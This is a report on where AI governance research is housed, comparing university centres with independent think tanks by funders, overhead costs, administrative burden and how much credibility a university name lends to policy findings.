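# University centres and independent think tanks as homes for AI governance research

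## What are the two kinds of home, and who pays for them?

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that could influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. It draws on law, political science, economics and computer science, and philanthropists pay for much of it. A donor who wants to fund more of this research chooses mainly between research centres inside universities and independent think tanks, though some organisations are hybrids of the two.

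The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the field's best-known groups, has had both kinds of home. By its own account, its predecessors include a Yale research group of 2016 and an Oxford programme of 2017. The political scientist Allan Dafoe then founded the centre in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021.

### Four tests

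A group's name is a poor guide to whether it is part of a university or independent. Both kinds of group use "centre", "institute" and "initiative", and GovAI still had "Centre" in its name after it left Oxford. It is more useful to ask who employs the staff, who signs the grant agreement, who can stop a hire, and who owns the name.

A university centre has no legal existence of its own. The university employs its researchers, and a university officer signs its grant agreements, even if the centre's director raised all the money. The host department, which is the faculty or school that administers the centre, sits between the director and the central administration and can approve or block the centre's hiring and fundraising. Some centres also belong to a larger institute. At Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity houses three university research centres, including the Centre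 for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), and runs master's and doctoral programmes.

An independent think tank is a nonprofit policy research organisation with its own board and bank account. It employs its staff directly, signs its own grant agreements and owns its name. The director can hire anyone the board and budget allow. GovAI's board, whose members come from academia, philanthropy and policy, now supervises it as a host department would in a university.

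The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, is a university-based think tank, meaning that it works like a think tank but is legally part of a university. Policymakers' questions help set its research agenda, and it produces analysis for decision-makers. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, Georgetown's rules on financial conflicts of interest apply to it, and online donors have to select "Other" on the gift form and type in the centre's name. CSET also has its own rules, under which staff disclose outside interests to their managers for an internal register. But on the four tests it is a university centre, and a hiring freeze across Georgetown could apply to it as easily as to any other part of the university.

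### Kinds of grant

The terms of the funding matter nearly as much as the kind of home. A general support grant can be spent on any part of the recipient's work, while a project grant pays for one stated purpose. GovAI has had both from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* records two general support grants totalling $2,995,207. Longterm Wiki also lists $441,613 for "field-building", which GovAI intended to spend on research and on bringing new people into the field. That purpose is so broad that a project grant of this kind can be much like general support.

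A narrow project grant may pay someone to study export rules for computer chips, but it won't pay that person for three idle months before the next project. It can pay the accountant only through whatever the funder allows for indirect costs, also called overhead, which are general running costs that nobody can assign to one project. For universities, Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps this allowance at 10% of direct costs.

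A founding grant is the large first gift that sets up a centre or think tank, and it usually covers a fixed number of years. CSET began with $55 million over five years from Coefficient Giving, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a compilation of the field's events and grants up to June 2026. Coefficient Giving also gave $5.6 million over two years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley.

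Fixed-term contracts in grant-funded research often end when the grant does, so someone who joins in the fourth year of a five-year grant may get a one-year job. Ordinary grants can be shorter than five years. *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance work with a January 2026 deadline, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. An independent think tank can offer open-ended contracts on the same money, but its board then carries the risk that the grant won't be renewed.

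Some projects have no legal status and use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money for them. Large projects do this too. Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that ten foundations launched in October 2025 (Klein, 2026, *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)*), has a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor signs for the money and may employ the staff, so on two of the four tests a sponsored project can be closer to a university centre than to a think tank, even though it looks independent from the outside.

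Operating inside another charity causes friction, including for funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that started as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors.

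### The funders

On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

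*A genealogy of AI safety* describes the change as a move away from a single anchor donor, but about four-fifths of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 still came from one couple, through Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total at over $1 billion across all causes, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

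The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019 and distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It has little permanent grantmaking staff and relies on part-time recommenders to decide who gets what. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of that at 86%. Its main round for 2026 came to $63.13 million.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is both an advocacy group and a funder. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, it has given more than $25 million in grants. Its 2025 list has eight grants totalling $7.08 million. Manifund notes that FLI does not accept unsolicited requests.

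The other two funders are older foundations. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports university research across the disciplines, gave CFI its founding grant, and CFI's full name begins with "Leverhulme". The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American foundation that funds work well beyond AI, is one of six donors that CSET lists as giving between $1 million and $10 million. CSET lists only Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, in the band above that.

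### How concentrated is the money?

The newest figures cover AI safety as a whole, of which governance is one part. Manifund estimated on 1 November 2026 that Coefficient Giving had donated $409 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with $60 million, and SFF third with $35 million. The available 2025 figures for all funders total about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 72%. The estimates are rough and count some dollars twice, because funders also give to one another, but no plausible correction would change the order.

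The same calculation for 2026 gives a lower share, about 54% of $1.85 billion, even though Coefficient Giving expected to more than double its own giving. The fall depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. Manifund counts $250 million from the foundation, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Excluding the $250 million, the share is 62%.

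Counting funders also overstates how many separate fortunes the money comes from. Moskovitz joined SFF as a second donor in 2026 and gave $29.03 million, or 46%, of its main round. A research group with grants from both Coefficient Giving and SFF may therefore get most of its budget from one donor, even if its annual report lists several funders. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces a public database of AI safety grants, counts more than 700 funders since 2003, but the many small ones together give little of the money.

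The evidence on governance funding alone is patchier and mostly older. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Coefficient Giving, over $600,000 from SFF and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022). About four-fifths of that money came from Coefficient Giving. Across the field, *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that itemised governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Excluding 2019, the year of CSET's founding grant, its yearly totals for that period add up to $34.2 million, far less than the $55 million that Coefficient Giving committed to CSET in a single decision. The compilation certainly misses a lot of funding, so its governance totals are better read as minimums. Its itemised grants for all of AI safety from 2024 to mid-2026 come to about $335 million, less than Coefficient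 Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

Groups that work on AI's present-day effects on rights and society draw on a partly different set of foundations, but they also depend heavily on a few funders. The European AI & Society Fund surveyed its grantees for *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). The grantees named 41 philanthropic funders but relied heavily on three of them (the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate) for core funding, or general support. Several were already worried about strategy reviews at some of these foundations.

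The concentration of funding has also become a political argument. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks described public distrust of AI as manufactured, citing the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The concentration is clear from the funders' own numbers, but a tally of grants can't establish that it explains public distrust of AI.

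For a research group, the more immediate worry is that its donors could all run short of money at once. FTX's charitable fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI companies. If so, a fall in AI share prices would hit several of the field's largest donors together, and having a second funder would protect a group less than it seems to.

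### The institutions

Coefficient Giving appears in the table under its present name, although all the founding money it gave dates from its years as Open Philanthropy.

| Institution | Host | Founded | First large funder | Legal form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | University of Oxford | 2005 | James Martin | University centre | Closed April 2024 |
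| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | University of Oxford | 2018 | Coefficient Giving | University centre | Closed 2025 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | None since 2021; before that, FHI | 2018 | Coefficient Giving | Independent think tank | Active |
| AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School, University of Oxford | By 2024 | Unclear | University centre | Active |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | University of Cambridge | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | University centre | Active |
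| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | University of Cambridge | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | University centre | Active |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Georgetown University | 2019 | Coefficient Giving | University-based think tank | Active |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | Coefficient Giving | University centre | Active |
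| AI Now Institute | None; at first, New York University | 2017 | Unclear | Independent think tank | Active |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Stanford University | 2019 | Craig Newmark | University centre | Largely wound down in 2024 |

Some of the founding years are uncertain. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates CSER to 2013 and CFI to 2015, while *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, dates FHI to 2003. A centre's announcement, first grant and opening can fall in different years, so conclusions should not depend much on a gap of one or two years. The Stanford observatory studied online abuse and disinformation, which are related to AI governance more than part of it.

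Ten institutions are too few for statistical analysis, and they were not randomly assigned to be university centres or independent think tanks. A centre that closed may have had a difficult host, a difficult founder or a donor who moved on, and often more than one of these. Where experiments and cost data from other fields are relevant to the choice, they can be stronger evidence than the AI cases.

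This report compares the two kinds of home on six criteria. Credibility is how much readers, especially policymakers, believe a finding because of who published it. Speed is the time from a question to a usable answer, including the staff time and delays involved in hiring, spending and publishing. Overhead is the part of a grant spent on general running costs instead of research. Access is how easily researchers can reach the officials and legislators who might use their work. Independence from funders is the freedom to choose questions and publish answers that a donor would dislike. Survival is whether the group continues the work after its founder leaves or its largest grant ends.

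## What does a million-dollar grant buy in each home?

Grant-funded research also needs people to run the payroll, check contracts and keep the building open. A university often pays for a large part of this work from its own funds, while an independent think tank has to raise all of the money from donors.

### How American universities set their overhead rates

An American university negotiates its overhead rate with the federal government every two to four years. It sorts its audited past costs into pools, such as administration and building maintenance, and assigns part of each pool to research. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a study that two university associations commissioned, describes reviews that can last months and include a visit to check how the university uses its space. Fundraising, athletics and classrooms don't count towards the rate. Administration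 counts only up to 26% of the direct costs in the calculation, a limit the government set in 1991 after Congress investigated universities' charges.

The negotiated rate is a percentage on top of direct costs. At 50%, a project with $100,000 in direct costs brings the university another $50,000, a third of the total grant. But the rate applies to only some direct costs, including salaries, travel and supplies, and not to major equipment or most of the money passed on to partner institutions.

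These exclusions are a large part of why universities receive less than their negotiated rates suggest. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025), in *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*, studied more than 350 institutions with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The institutions' negotiated rates averaged 58%, but the indirect cost payments they received from NIH averaged 42% of direct costs. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, the three economists' brief for the Washington think tank IFP, gives the example of a hypothetical university with a 60% rate and a project with $1 million in direct costs, of which $275,000 is excluded. The university receives 60% of the remaining $725,000, or $435,000, so its effective rate is 43.5%. Some types of NIH grant also pay less than the full rate.

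Much of the gap of 16 cents per dollar of direct costs comes from how the percentage is calculated, not from money universities lose. Dividing the same overhead by a smaller base gives a higher percentage. Whether universities lose money overall is disputed. According to Attain Partners, they reported $6.8 billion in unrecovered indirect costs in the 2023 fiscal year, not counting administration above the 26% limit. Azoulay, interviewed by Ruiz (2025) in *How to Save Science Funding*, was sceptical of such figures, saying that university administrators have an incentive to claim losses and that nobody knows whether universities recover too little or too much.

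These rates fit a policy centre poorly. It spends nearly all its money on salaries, so few of its costs are excluded and the host could charge it close to the full negotiated rate. But that rate averages in the cost of laboratories and expensive equipment that the centre never uses. The off-campus rate may be a better guide to the overhead of desk-based work. Eckhart Queenan, Etzel and Prasad (2016), in *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy*, put it at around 25%, against 45% or more on campus. A policy centre still needs offices, so its true figure is probably between the two.

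### What private funders pay

Private funders usually pay universities much less for overhead than the government does. *The distribution of indirect cost recovery in academic research* (Graddy-Reed, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) found lower overhead recovery on grants from nonfederal funders. Coefficient Giving allows universities overhead of up to 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant can include $10 of overhead. In a $100 grant, $10 would exceed the limit because it is about 11% of the remaining $90.

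The current policy also bars the main grantee from charging overhead on money it passes to subgrantees or subcontractors. If a centre sends $200,000 of its $1 million in direct costs to a partner, the most overhead its host can charge falls from $100,000 to $80,000. The policy sets no cap for independent nonprofits, so a think tank can include its real running costs in its budget and argue for them.

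Several older foundations have raised their indirect-cost rates. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues describe 15% as the usual foundation rate in 2016, when the Ford Foundation doubled its own to 20%. The MacArthur Foundation replaced a 15% cap with a flat 29% on eligible project grants in 2020, according to Funding for Real Change's *Synthesis report*. The Annie E. Casey Foundation raised its rate from 10% to 20%.

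These changes followed research into nonprofits' actual indirect costs. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Bridgespan, examined the accounts of 20 well-known nonprofits and found indirect costs of between 21% and 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. For research laboratories the median was 63%. The organisation at 89% was a biomedical laboratory that spent the equivalent of 57% of its direct costs on buildings and equipment, 24% on administration and 8% on knowledge management. The last two total 32%, which is a rough guide to a research organisation's indirect costs excluding premises. A separate 2018 study of foundation grantees, which Funding for Real Change cites, found a range of 12% to 60% and a median of 31%.

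The 20 nonprofits were not a random sample, but Bridgespan's *How Great Donors Invest in Grantee Success* notes that others, including accounting firms, have repeated the analysis three times. MacArthur's 29% comes from the tax filings of 137,000 American nonprofits, which may be unreliable. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues compared such filings with the accounts of eight organisations and found that the two frequently disagreed. Still, 30% to 40% is a reasonable guess for a think tank that reports its costs honestly. Fundraising would add to that figure, because Bridgespan left it out and a think tank has to do a lot of it.

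### The same grant in different homes

Suppose a donor gives $1.1 million to a university centre under the 10% cap on indirect costs. Research gets $1 million and the university gets $100,000. If the university's true indirect costs are 60% of direct costs, or $600,000, it must find the other $500,000 elsewhere. If they are 25%, it must find $150,000.

An independent think tank has nobody to cover a shortfall, so its running costs come out of the $1.1 million. If its indirect costs are 40% of its direct costs, it has about $786,000 left for research. A sponsored project pays its fiscal sponsor a fee, commonly between 5% and 15% of the money received. At 10% of the whole grant, the fee is $110,000. This is slightly more than the university's share, because Coefficient Giving calculates the university's 10% on direct costs alone.

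| Home | Assumption | Left for research | Running costs paid from the grant | Shortfall for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre, 10% cap | True indirect costs of 60% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| University centre, 10% cap | True indirect costs of 25% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| University centre, no cap | Host charges 60% in full | $687,500 | $412,500 | None |
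| Independent think tank | True indirect costs of 29% | $853,000 | $247,000 | None |
| Independent think tank | True indirect costs of 40% | $786,000 | $314,000 | None |
| Fiscally sponsored project | Fee of 10% of the grant | $990,000 | $110,000 | None |

On these assumptions, the capped university centre does the most research per donated dollar, but only because the university pays the overhead above the cap. Without the cap, it would do less research than the think tank. Independence doesn't automatically lower overhead. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat report in their IFP brief that independent research institutes tend to have higher overhead rates than universities, possibly because the 26% limit on administration applies only to universities. But those institutes mostly do medical research, and GovAI expected lower overhead outside Oxford than inside it.

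The table overstates the research budgets of both the university centre and the sponsored project. On top of the fee, a sponsored project usually pays for its own office and someone to run it. If that costs $100,000, its research budget falls to $890,000. A university centre often hires its own manager and events staff and lists their salaries as direct costs, whereas a think tank would count them as overhead. If $150,000 of the centre's $1 million pays for such staff, $850,000 is left for research, about the same as at the think tank with indirect costs of 29%.

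An independent organisation needs accounts, an audit, insurance and a functioning board even if it has only four researchers. If these cost $250,000 a year, they would take up a quarter of a $1 million budget but only 5% of a $5 million one. A small group therefore has a good financial reason to start inside a university or under a fiscal sponsor, though that reason weakens as the group grows.

### Full economic costing in the UK

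British universities calculate a project's full economic cost by adding a share of the cost of buildings, central services and permanent academics' time to what the project spends directly. The charges for buildings and central services rise with the number of researchers, even if the project buys no equipment. The government's research councils normally pay 80% of the full economic cost.

Charities generally pay less. Many, including the Leverhulme Trust, cover only a project's direct costs, such as a new researcher's salary and travel, and not buildings or central services. Suppose a centre has direct costs of £1 million and a full economic cost of £1.6 million. A research council would pay £1.28 million. Coefficient Giving's cap would allow £1.1 million, or 69% of the full cost, and a charity that paid only direct costs would give £1 million, or 63%. In practice, universities recover even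 less on charity-funded research, under 60% of the full cost in recent years, according to their costing returns.

In England the government makes up part of the difference through the Charity Research Support Fund. A university's share depends on how much research money it wins from British charities in open competition. Grants from American foundations don't count, nor do gifts that a centre's director negotiates in private. So although Leverhulme pays nothing towards overheads and Coefficient Giving pays 10%, a competitive Leverhulme grant also brings in public money. That money goes to the university, and the centre may not receive any of it.

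### Does the cap give a host a reason to limit growth?

If a host's costs rise in step with a centre's budget, each new grant makes the host poorer. With true indirect costs of 60%, a centre that grows from $1 million to $4 million a year in direct costs increases the host's annual shortfall from $500,000 to $2 million. A dean who refuses the centre's next grant application is only protecting the budget from a larger shortfall.

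But this decision should depend on the costs a new project adds, not on average costs. The host already has a library, a payroll system and a legal office, and a few more researchers add little to their cost. If there are empty offices, a new $1 million project might add only $80,000 to the host's costs, so the $100,000 the host receives would leave it slightly better off. Once the building is full, the next few hires may require renting another floor. So a cap is likely to matter little at first, then quite suddenly when the centre outgrows the space and staff the host can spare.

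The most direct evidence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Azoulay teaches. Azoulay told Ruiz that researchers there need special authorisation from the provost to accept foundation grants with low overhead, and that they don't always get it. The provost has a fund that can make up the missing overhead under certain conditions, but getting the money takes many meetings and a good deal of persuasion. Because the fund is limited and the provost controls it, low-overhead grants are in effect rationed, so the cap does seem to restrict how much of this work MIT accepts. But this is one professor's account of one rich university. A poorer university might refuse such grants sooner, or it might want them more.

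Foundations also supply only about 6% of the money for American university research, against 55% from the federal government, according to survey figures that Gross cites in the same interview. A whole university can absorb losses on a source that small, but a host department may not be able to. The shortfall is a serious problem for a small humanities faculty that has to house a centre with a budget as large as its own without help from the central administration.

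Hosts have other reasons to block growth. They may worry about what happens to staff when a grant ends or about a centre's reputation, or they may want the rooms for other uses. FHI's unspent grant at Oxford fits these explanations as well as it fits a host receiving too little overhead. Distinguishing between them would require records of which grants and hires a university refused, and at what overhead rates.

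Donors can weaken the incentive without changing the cap. Azoulay points out that foundation grants can often list as direct costs some things the government would treat as indirect, such as a share of a research facility. For a policy centre, the equivalent would be rent or a finance officer's salary. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues looked at ten grantees of one major foundation and found that seven received extra money through some kind of work-around. One foundation official described "creating a separate institute that the foundation could fund directly." A low overhead cap can therefore push a donor towards founding an independent organisation, even if the donor has no strong view on where the research should happen.

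### The dispute over a 15% federal cap

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15% for indirect costs on its grants. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced similar caps. NIH's argument, as Azoulay summarised it to Ruiz, was that universities accept 15% or less from foundations, so the government should not have to pay more.

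Azoulay and Gross think comparing foundation and federal overhead rates is misleading. Universities refuse some foundation grants, and foundations pay for some overhead under other budget headings. Foundations also rely on buildings and equipment that federal money helped pay for. If the government also paid the foundation rate, that infrastructure might not exist. In their IFP brief with Sampat, they estimate that a 15% overhead rate would cut most institutions' NIH funding by 15% to 20%.

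The courts stopped all four caps. A district court blocked the NIH policy in March 2025 and made its order permanent in April. On 5 January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that judgment, finding that the policy broke both a law on NIH's spending and the agency's own regulations (Ropes & Gray, *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision*, 2026). The administration then let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass and dropped its appeals in the other three cases, according to *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. Negotiated rates did not change in 2025. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 still included the 15% cap.

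The administration has since tried a less direct approach. On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for federal grants. The rules would not change how overhead rates are negotiated, but APLU's *Key Issues within OMB Uniform Guidance Revision Proposal* (2026) quotes a clause under which agencies should prefer institutions with lower rates, "all else being equal." A university could therefore lose grants because of its negotiated rate. In August the Department of Education proposed letting its secretary favour applicants that agree to charge less than their negotiated rate, or no overhead.

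None of this was settled in early December 2026. Congress has barred the White House from finalising its rule before 11 December (EDUCAUSE Review, *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements*, 2026), but the ban doesn't specifically mention the Education Department's proposal or a similar one from NSF. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November that agencies were copying the delayed rule into their own policies (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026). The Senate's spending bills for 2027 would lock in the rates that universities negotiated for 2024. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis from 19 November, calls this a meaningful constraint but notes that it wouldn't block the rule itself. University and research associations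 are asking Congress for a different system that accounts more precisely for what each project costs.

A centre funded by private grants isn't directly subject to any of these rules, but its host university probably is. A university that loses federal overhead will have less money to cover the shortfall on a grant that pays 10% overhead, and it may start asking the centre to cover its own costs. A donor choosing an American university in late 2026 should ask who will cover that shortfall if federal rates fall, and get the answer in writing.

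### Administrative burden and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Besides overhead, a grant carries an administrative burden, which is the time and delay involved in using the rest of the money. A centre can pay very little overhead and still wait months for a contract. Suppose a two-year grant provides $1 million for research and the university takes six months to hire anyone. A quarter of the planned research, worth $250,000, will happen late or not at all. That is more than the gap in the table between the capped university centre and either version of the think tank.

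Paying more overhead wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the extra money goes to the university as a whole and the centre's contracts still wait in the same queue. Independent organisations face administrative burdens too. Eckhart Queenan and colleagues report that some nonprofit chief executives spend up to 40% of their time negotiating over indirect costs or raising money to cover what grants don't. One grantee kept one budget with the real numbers and another for funders. General support would remove much of that work.

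The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) tries to reduce the burden without moving the researchers. It is a charity that hires people and buys things for university groups, free of charge. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, and its early work was with CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) records a grant of $403,890 for this work, on the grounds that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and events. The grant was meant to let BERI hire contractors and part-time staff, perhaps including software developers and research engineers.

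Much of what BERI provides is mundane. Its common purchases include equipment, software, food and an Uber account. In April 2026 it was hiring an assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, starting at 10 hours a week. A university could do all of this itself, but a researcher might spend days on the forms.

In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 of its users, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. They estimated that 35% of the projects BERI helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time. The respondents were judging a free service that they presumably wanted to keep, and more than half of those asked didn't answer. The figures can't show how much time BERI saves, but they suggest that delay was a bigger problem for its users than outright refusal.

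Demand has grown. By April 2026 BERI had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, and it put its 2025 grants at over $8.26 million. It has supported groups including Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, for which Open Philanthropy gave BERI $35,000.

The service is free to researchers because donors pay for it, and these are largely the same donors who fund the research. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. A funder that pays a university 10% overhead and also supports BERI is therefore spending more than 10% on administration. That may be a good bargain, since BERI spends its money on services that a centre lacks, while overhead goes into the host's general budget.

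BERI can't do everything a host does. The people it hires are BERI employees, so it can't give anyone a university post, and it can't overrule a host department that refuses to let a centre expand. It also has administrative problems of its own. In April 2026 it was looking for a deputy director to handle accounting, legal coordination, hiring and cross-border compliance, and eventually to run the organisation. BERI said the job would be split into five or six roles at a larger organisation.

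## Does a university name make policy research more believable?

A donor who funds research at a university has to accept delays and approvals, but gets the university's name on the work. Experiments with government officials suggest that this name can make research much more believable than the name of a think tank with well-known politics. The advantage over a think tank that readers see as neutral is much less certain, and none of the experiments was about AI.

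### Canadian officials and switched authors

Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, ran an experiment with policy analysts in British Columbia's provincial government. The analysts read short summaries of real studies on the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their tax. The studies came from academics, think tanks and research-based advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress. Half saw the true authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random and left the text unchanged. The analysts rated each study on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

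Analysts rated academic work as the most credible, followed by work from think tanks and then advocacy groups. Doberstein gives two examples in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* A study by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage studies when correctly attributed. Its odds of a higher rating nearly quadrupled when analysts thought University of Toronto academics had written it. An article by Toronto economists had 68% lower odds of a higher rating when analysts thought it came from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

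Changes in odds look larger than changes in the number of people persuaded. Suppose one analyst in three would call a study credible, which is odds of 1 to 2. Quadrupling the odds makes them 2 to 1, or two analysts in three. Cutting those new odds by 68% would leave about two analysts in five, so both effects are still very large for a change of name.

*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated the original experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, with a larger sample and more randomisation, and confirmed its findings. An earlier conference paper, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), counted 701 analysts across the four provinces.

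But both examples compare a university with a think tank known for its politics, and the analysts trusted sources much less if they saw them as ideological. Some of the lost credibility therefore comes from having a political side rather than from being outside a university. A group like GovAI, which has no obvious party allegiance, might lose much less than the Fraser Institute did.

It's also debatable whether the analysts were making a mistake. Doberstein thinks they were mostly prudent, because most think tank reports are closer to advocacy than to primary research. But the analysts may be giving academics "a free pass", even though academics also have biases and can leave inconvenient results unpublished.

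### A trial in Spanish town halls

An official who rates a study as credible may still do nothing about it. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, measured what officials did. They randomly divided 5,678 Spanish municipalities with some tourism into six groups of about 950. Mayors and councillors in five of the groups received the same emailed advice to add local festivals, landmarks and photographs to their town's Wikipedia page. An earlier randomised trial had found that such edits increased overnight stays by 9%. The advice cost almost nothing to follow, and anyone could check on Wikipedia whether a town had followed it.

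Only the institution presenting the research differed. Towns in four groups heard from a think tank or newspaper on either the same side of politics as their government or the opposite side. A fifth group heard from a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), a co-author of the study, on the university's letterhead. The sixth group heard nothing. The table shows how many towns' pages had a recommended edit between May and December 2022.

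| Who presented the research | Share of towns with an edit | Roughly, out of 950 towns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6% | 24 |
| Think tank on the same side | 4.2% | 40 |
| Newspaper on the same side | 4.2% | 40 |
| LSE professor | 3.5% | 33 |
| Newspaper on the opposite side | 3.0% | 28 |
| Think tank on the opposite side | 2.7% | 26 |

A politically friendly sender increased adoption by more than 65%, and an opposing one had no detectable effect. Adoption was 37% higher when the sender was the LSE professor, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), as could the gap between the professor and the friendly think tank (p = 0.34). The trial could reliably detect differences of about 2.6 percentage points between two groups, and the professor's effect was under one point. The results therefore don't establish that the university name had no effect, or that it was as effective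 as a political ally. The professor seems to have had a strong effect in towns run by the left and almost none in towns run by the right.

The averages suggest that, in a country split evenly between left and right, one partisan think tank writing to every town would do as well as the LSE professor. It would add about 1.7 points in half the towns and 0.2 in the rest, for an average of just over 0.9. Two think tanks that each wrote to their own side would do nearly twice as well. A donor who wants to reach both parties could pay for one neutral messenger or a pair of partisan ones, and the pair might be more effective.

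In 2023 García-Hombrados and colleagues ran a second experiment, this time on beliefs. They asked local politicians and officials about road signs that display the number of traffic deaths. Few expected the signs to do harm. The researchers then told them about a study in *Science* that found the signs increased accidents. The messenger was again a friendly think tank, an opposing one or LSE. Among 951 respondents, those who heard from a friendly think tank were 18 percentage points more likely to believe the study than those who heard from an opposing one. Those who heard from LSE were 21 points more likely to believe it than the opposing think tank's group, and the difference between the LSE and friendly think tank effects could be due to chance.

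So LSE was about as believable as a political ally, though it may have been less effective at getting people to act. All three groups knew that the study had appeared in *Science*, a leading journal, but people still discounted the research because they disliked the messenger.

### University or merely neutral?

If readers mainly dislike partisanship, a think tank could earn much of a university's credibility by being neutral. Jacobsen's *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?* provides some support for this. Jacobsen recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them choose between pairs of policies in areas such as health and housing. Some were told that research by an organisation described as nonpartisan, liberal or conservative had found one option more cost-effective.

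Without any research, 43% chose the more cost-effective option. Support for it rose by 12 percentage points when the research came from a nonpartisan source, 6 when the source was liberal and 4 when it was conservative. People tended to ignore research from the other political side, and the advantage of a nonpartisan source was largest among moderates. No university was involved, so a nonpartisan source could have a large effect without a university's name.

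However, Jacobsen could simply tell people that an organisation was nonpartisan, whereas a real think tank has to convince them. Its critics will look at its staff, its past recommendations and who pays for it. A university starts with a reputation built over a long time, mostly on other subjects.

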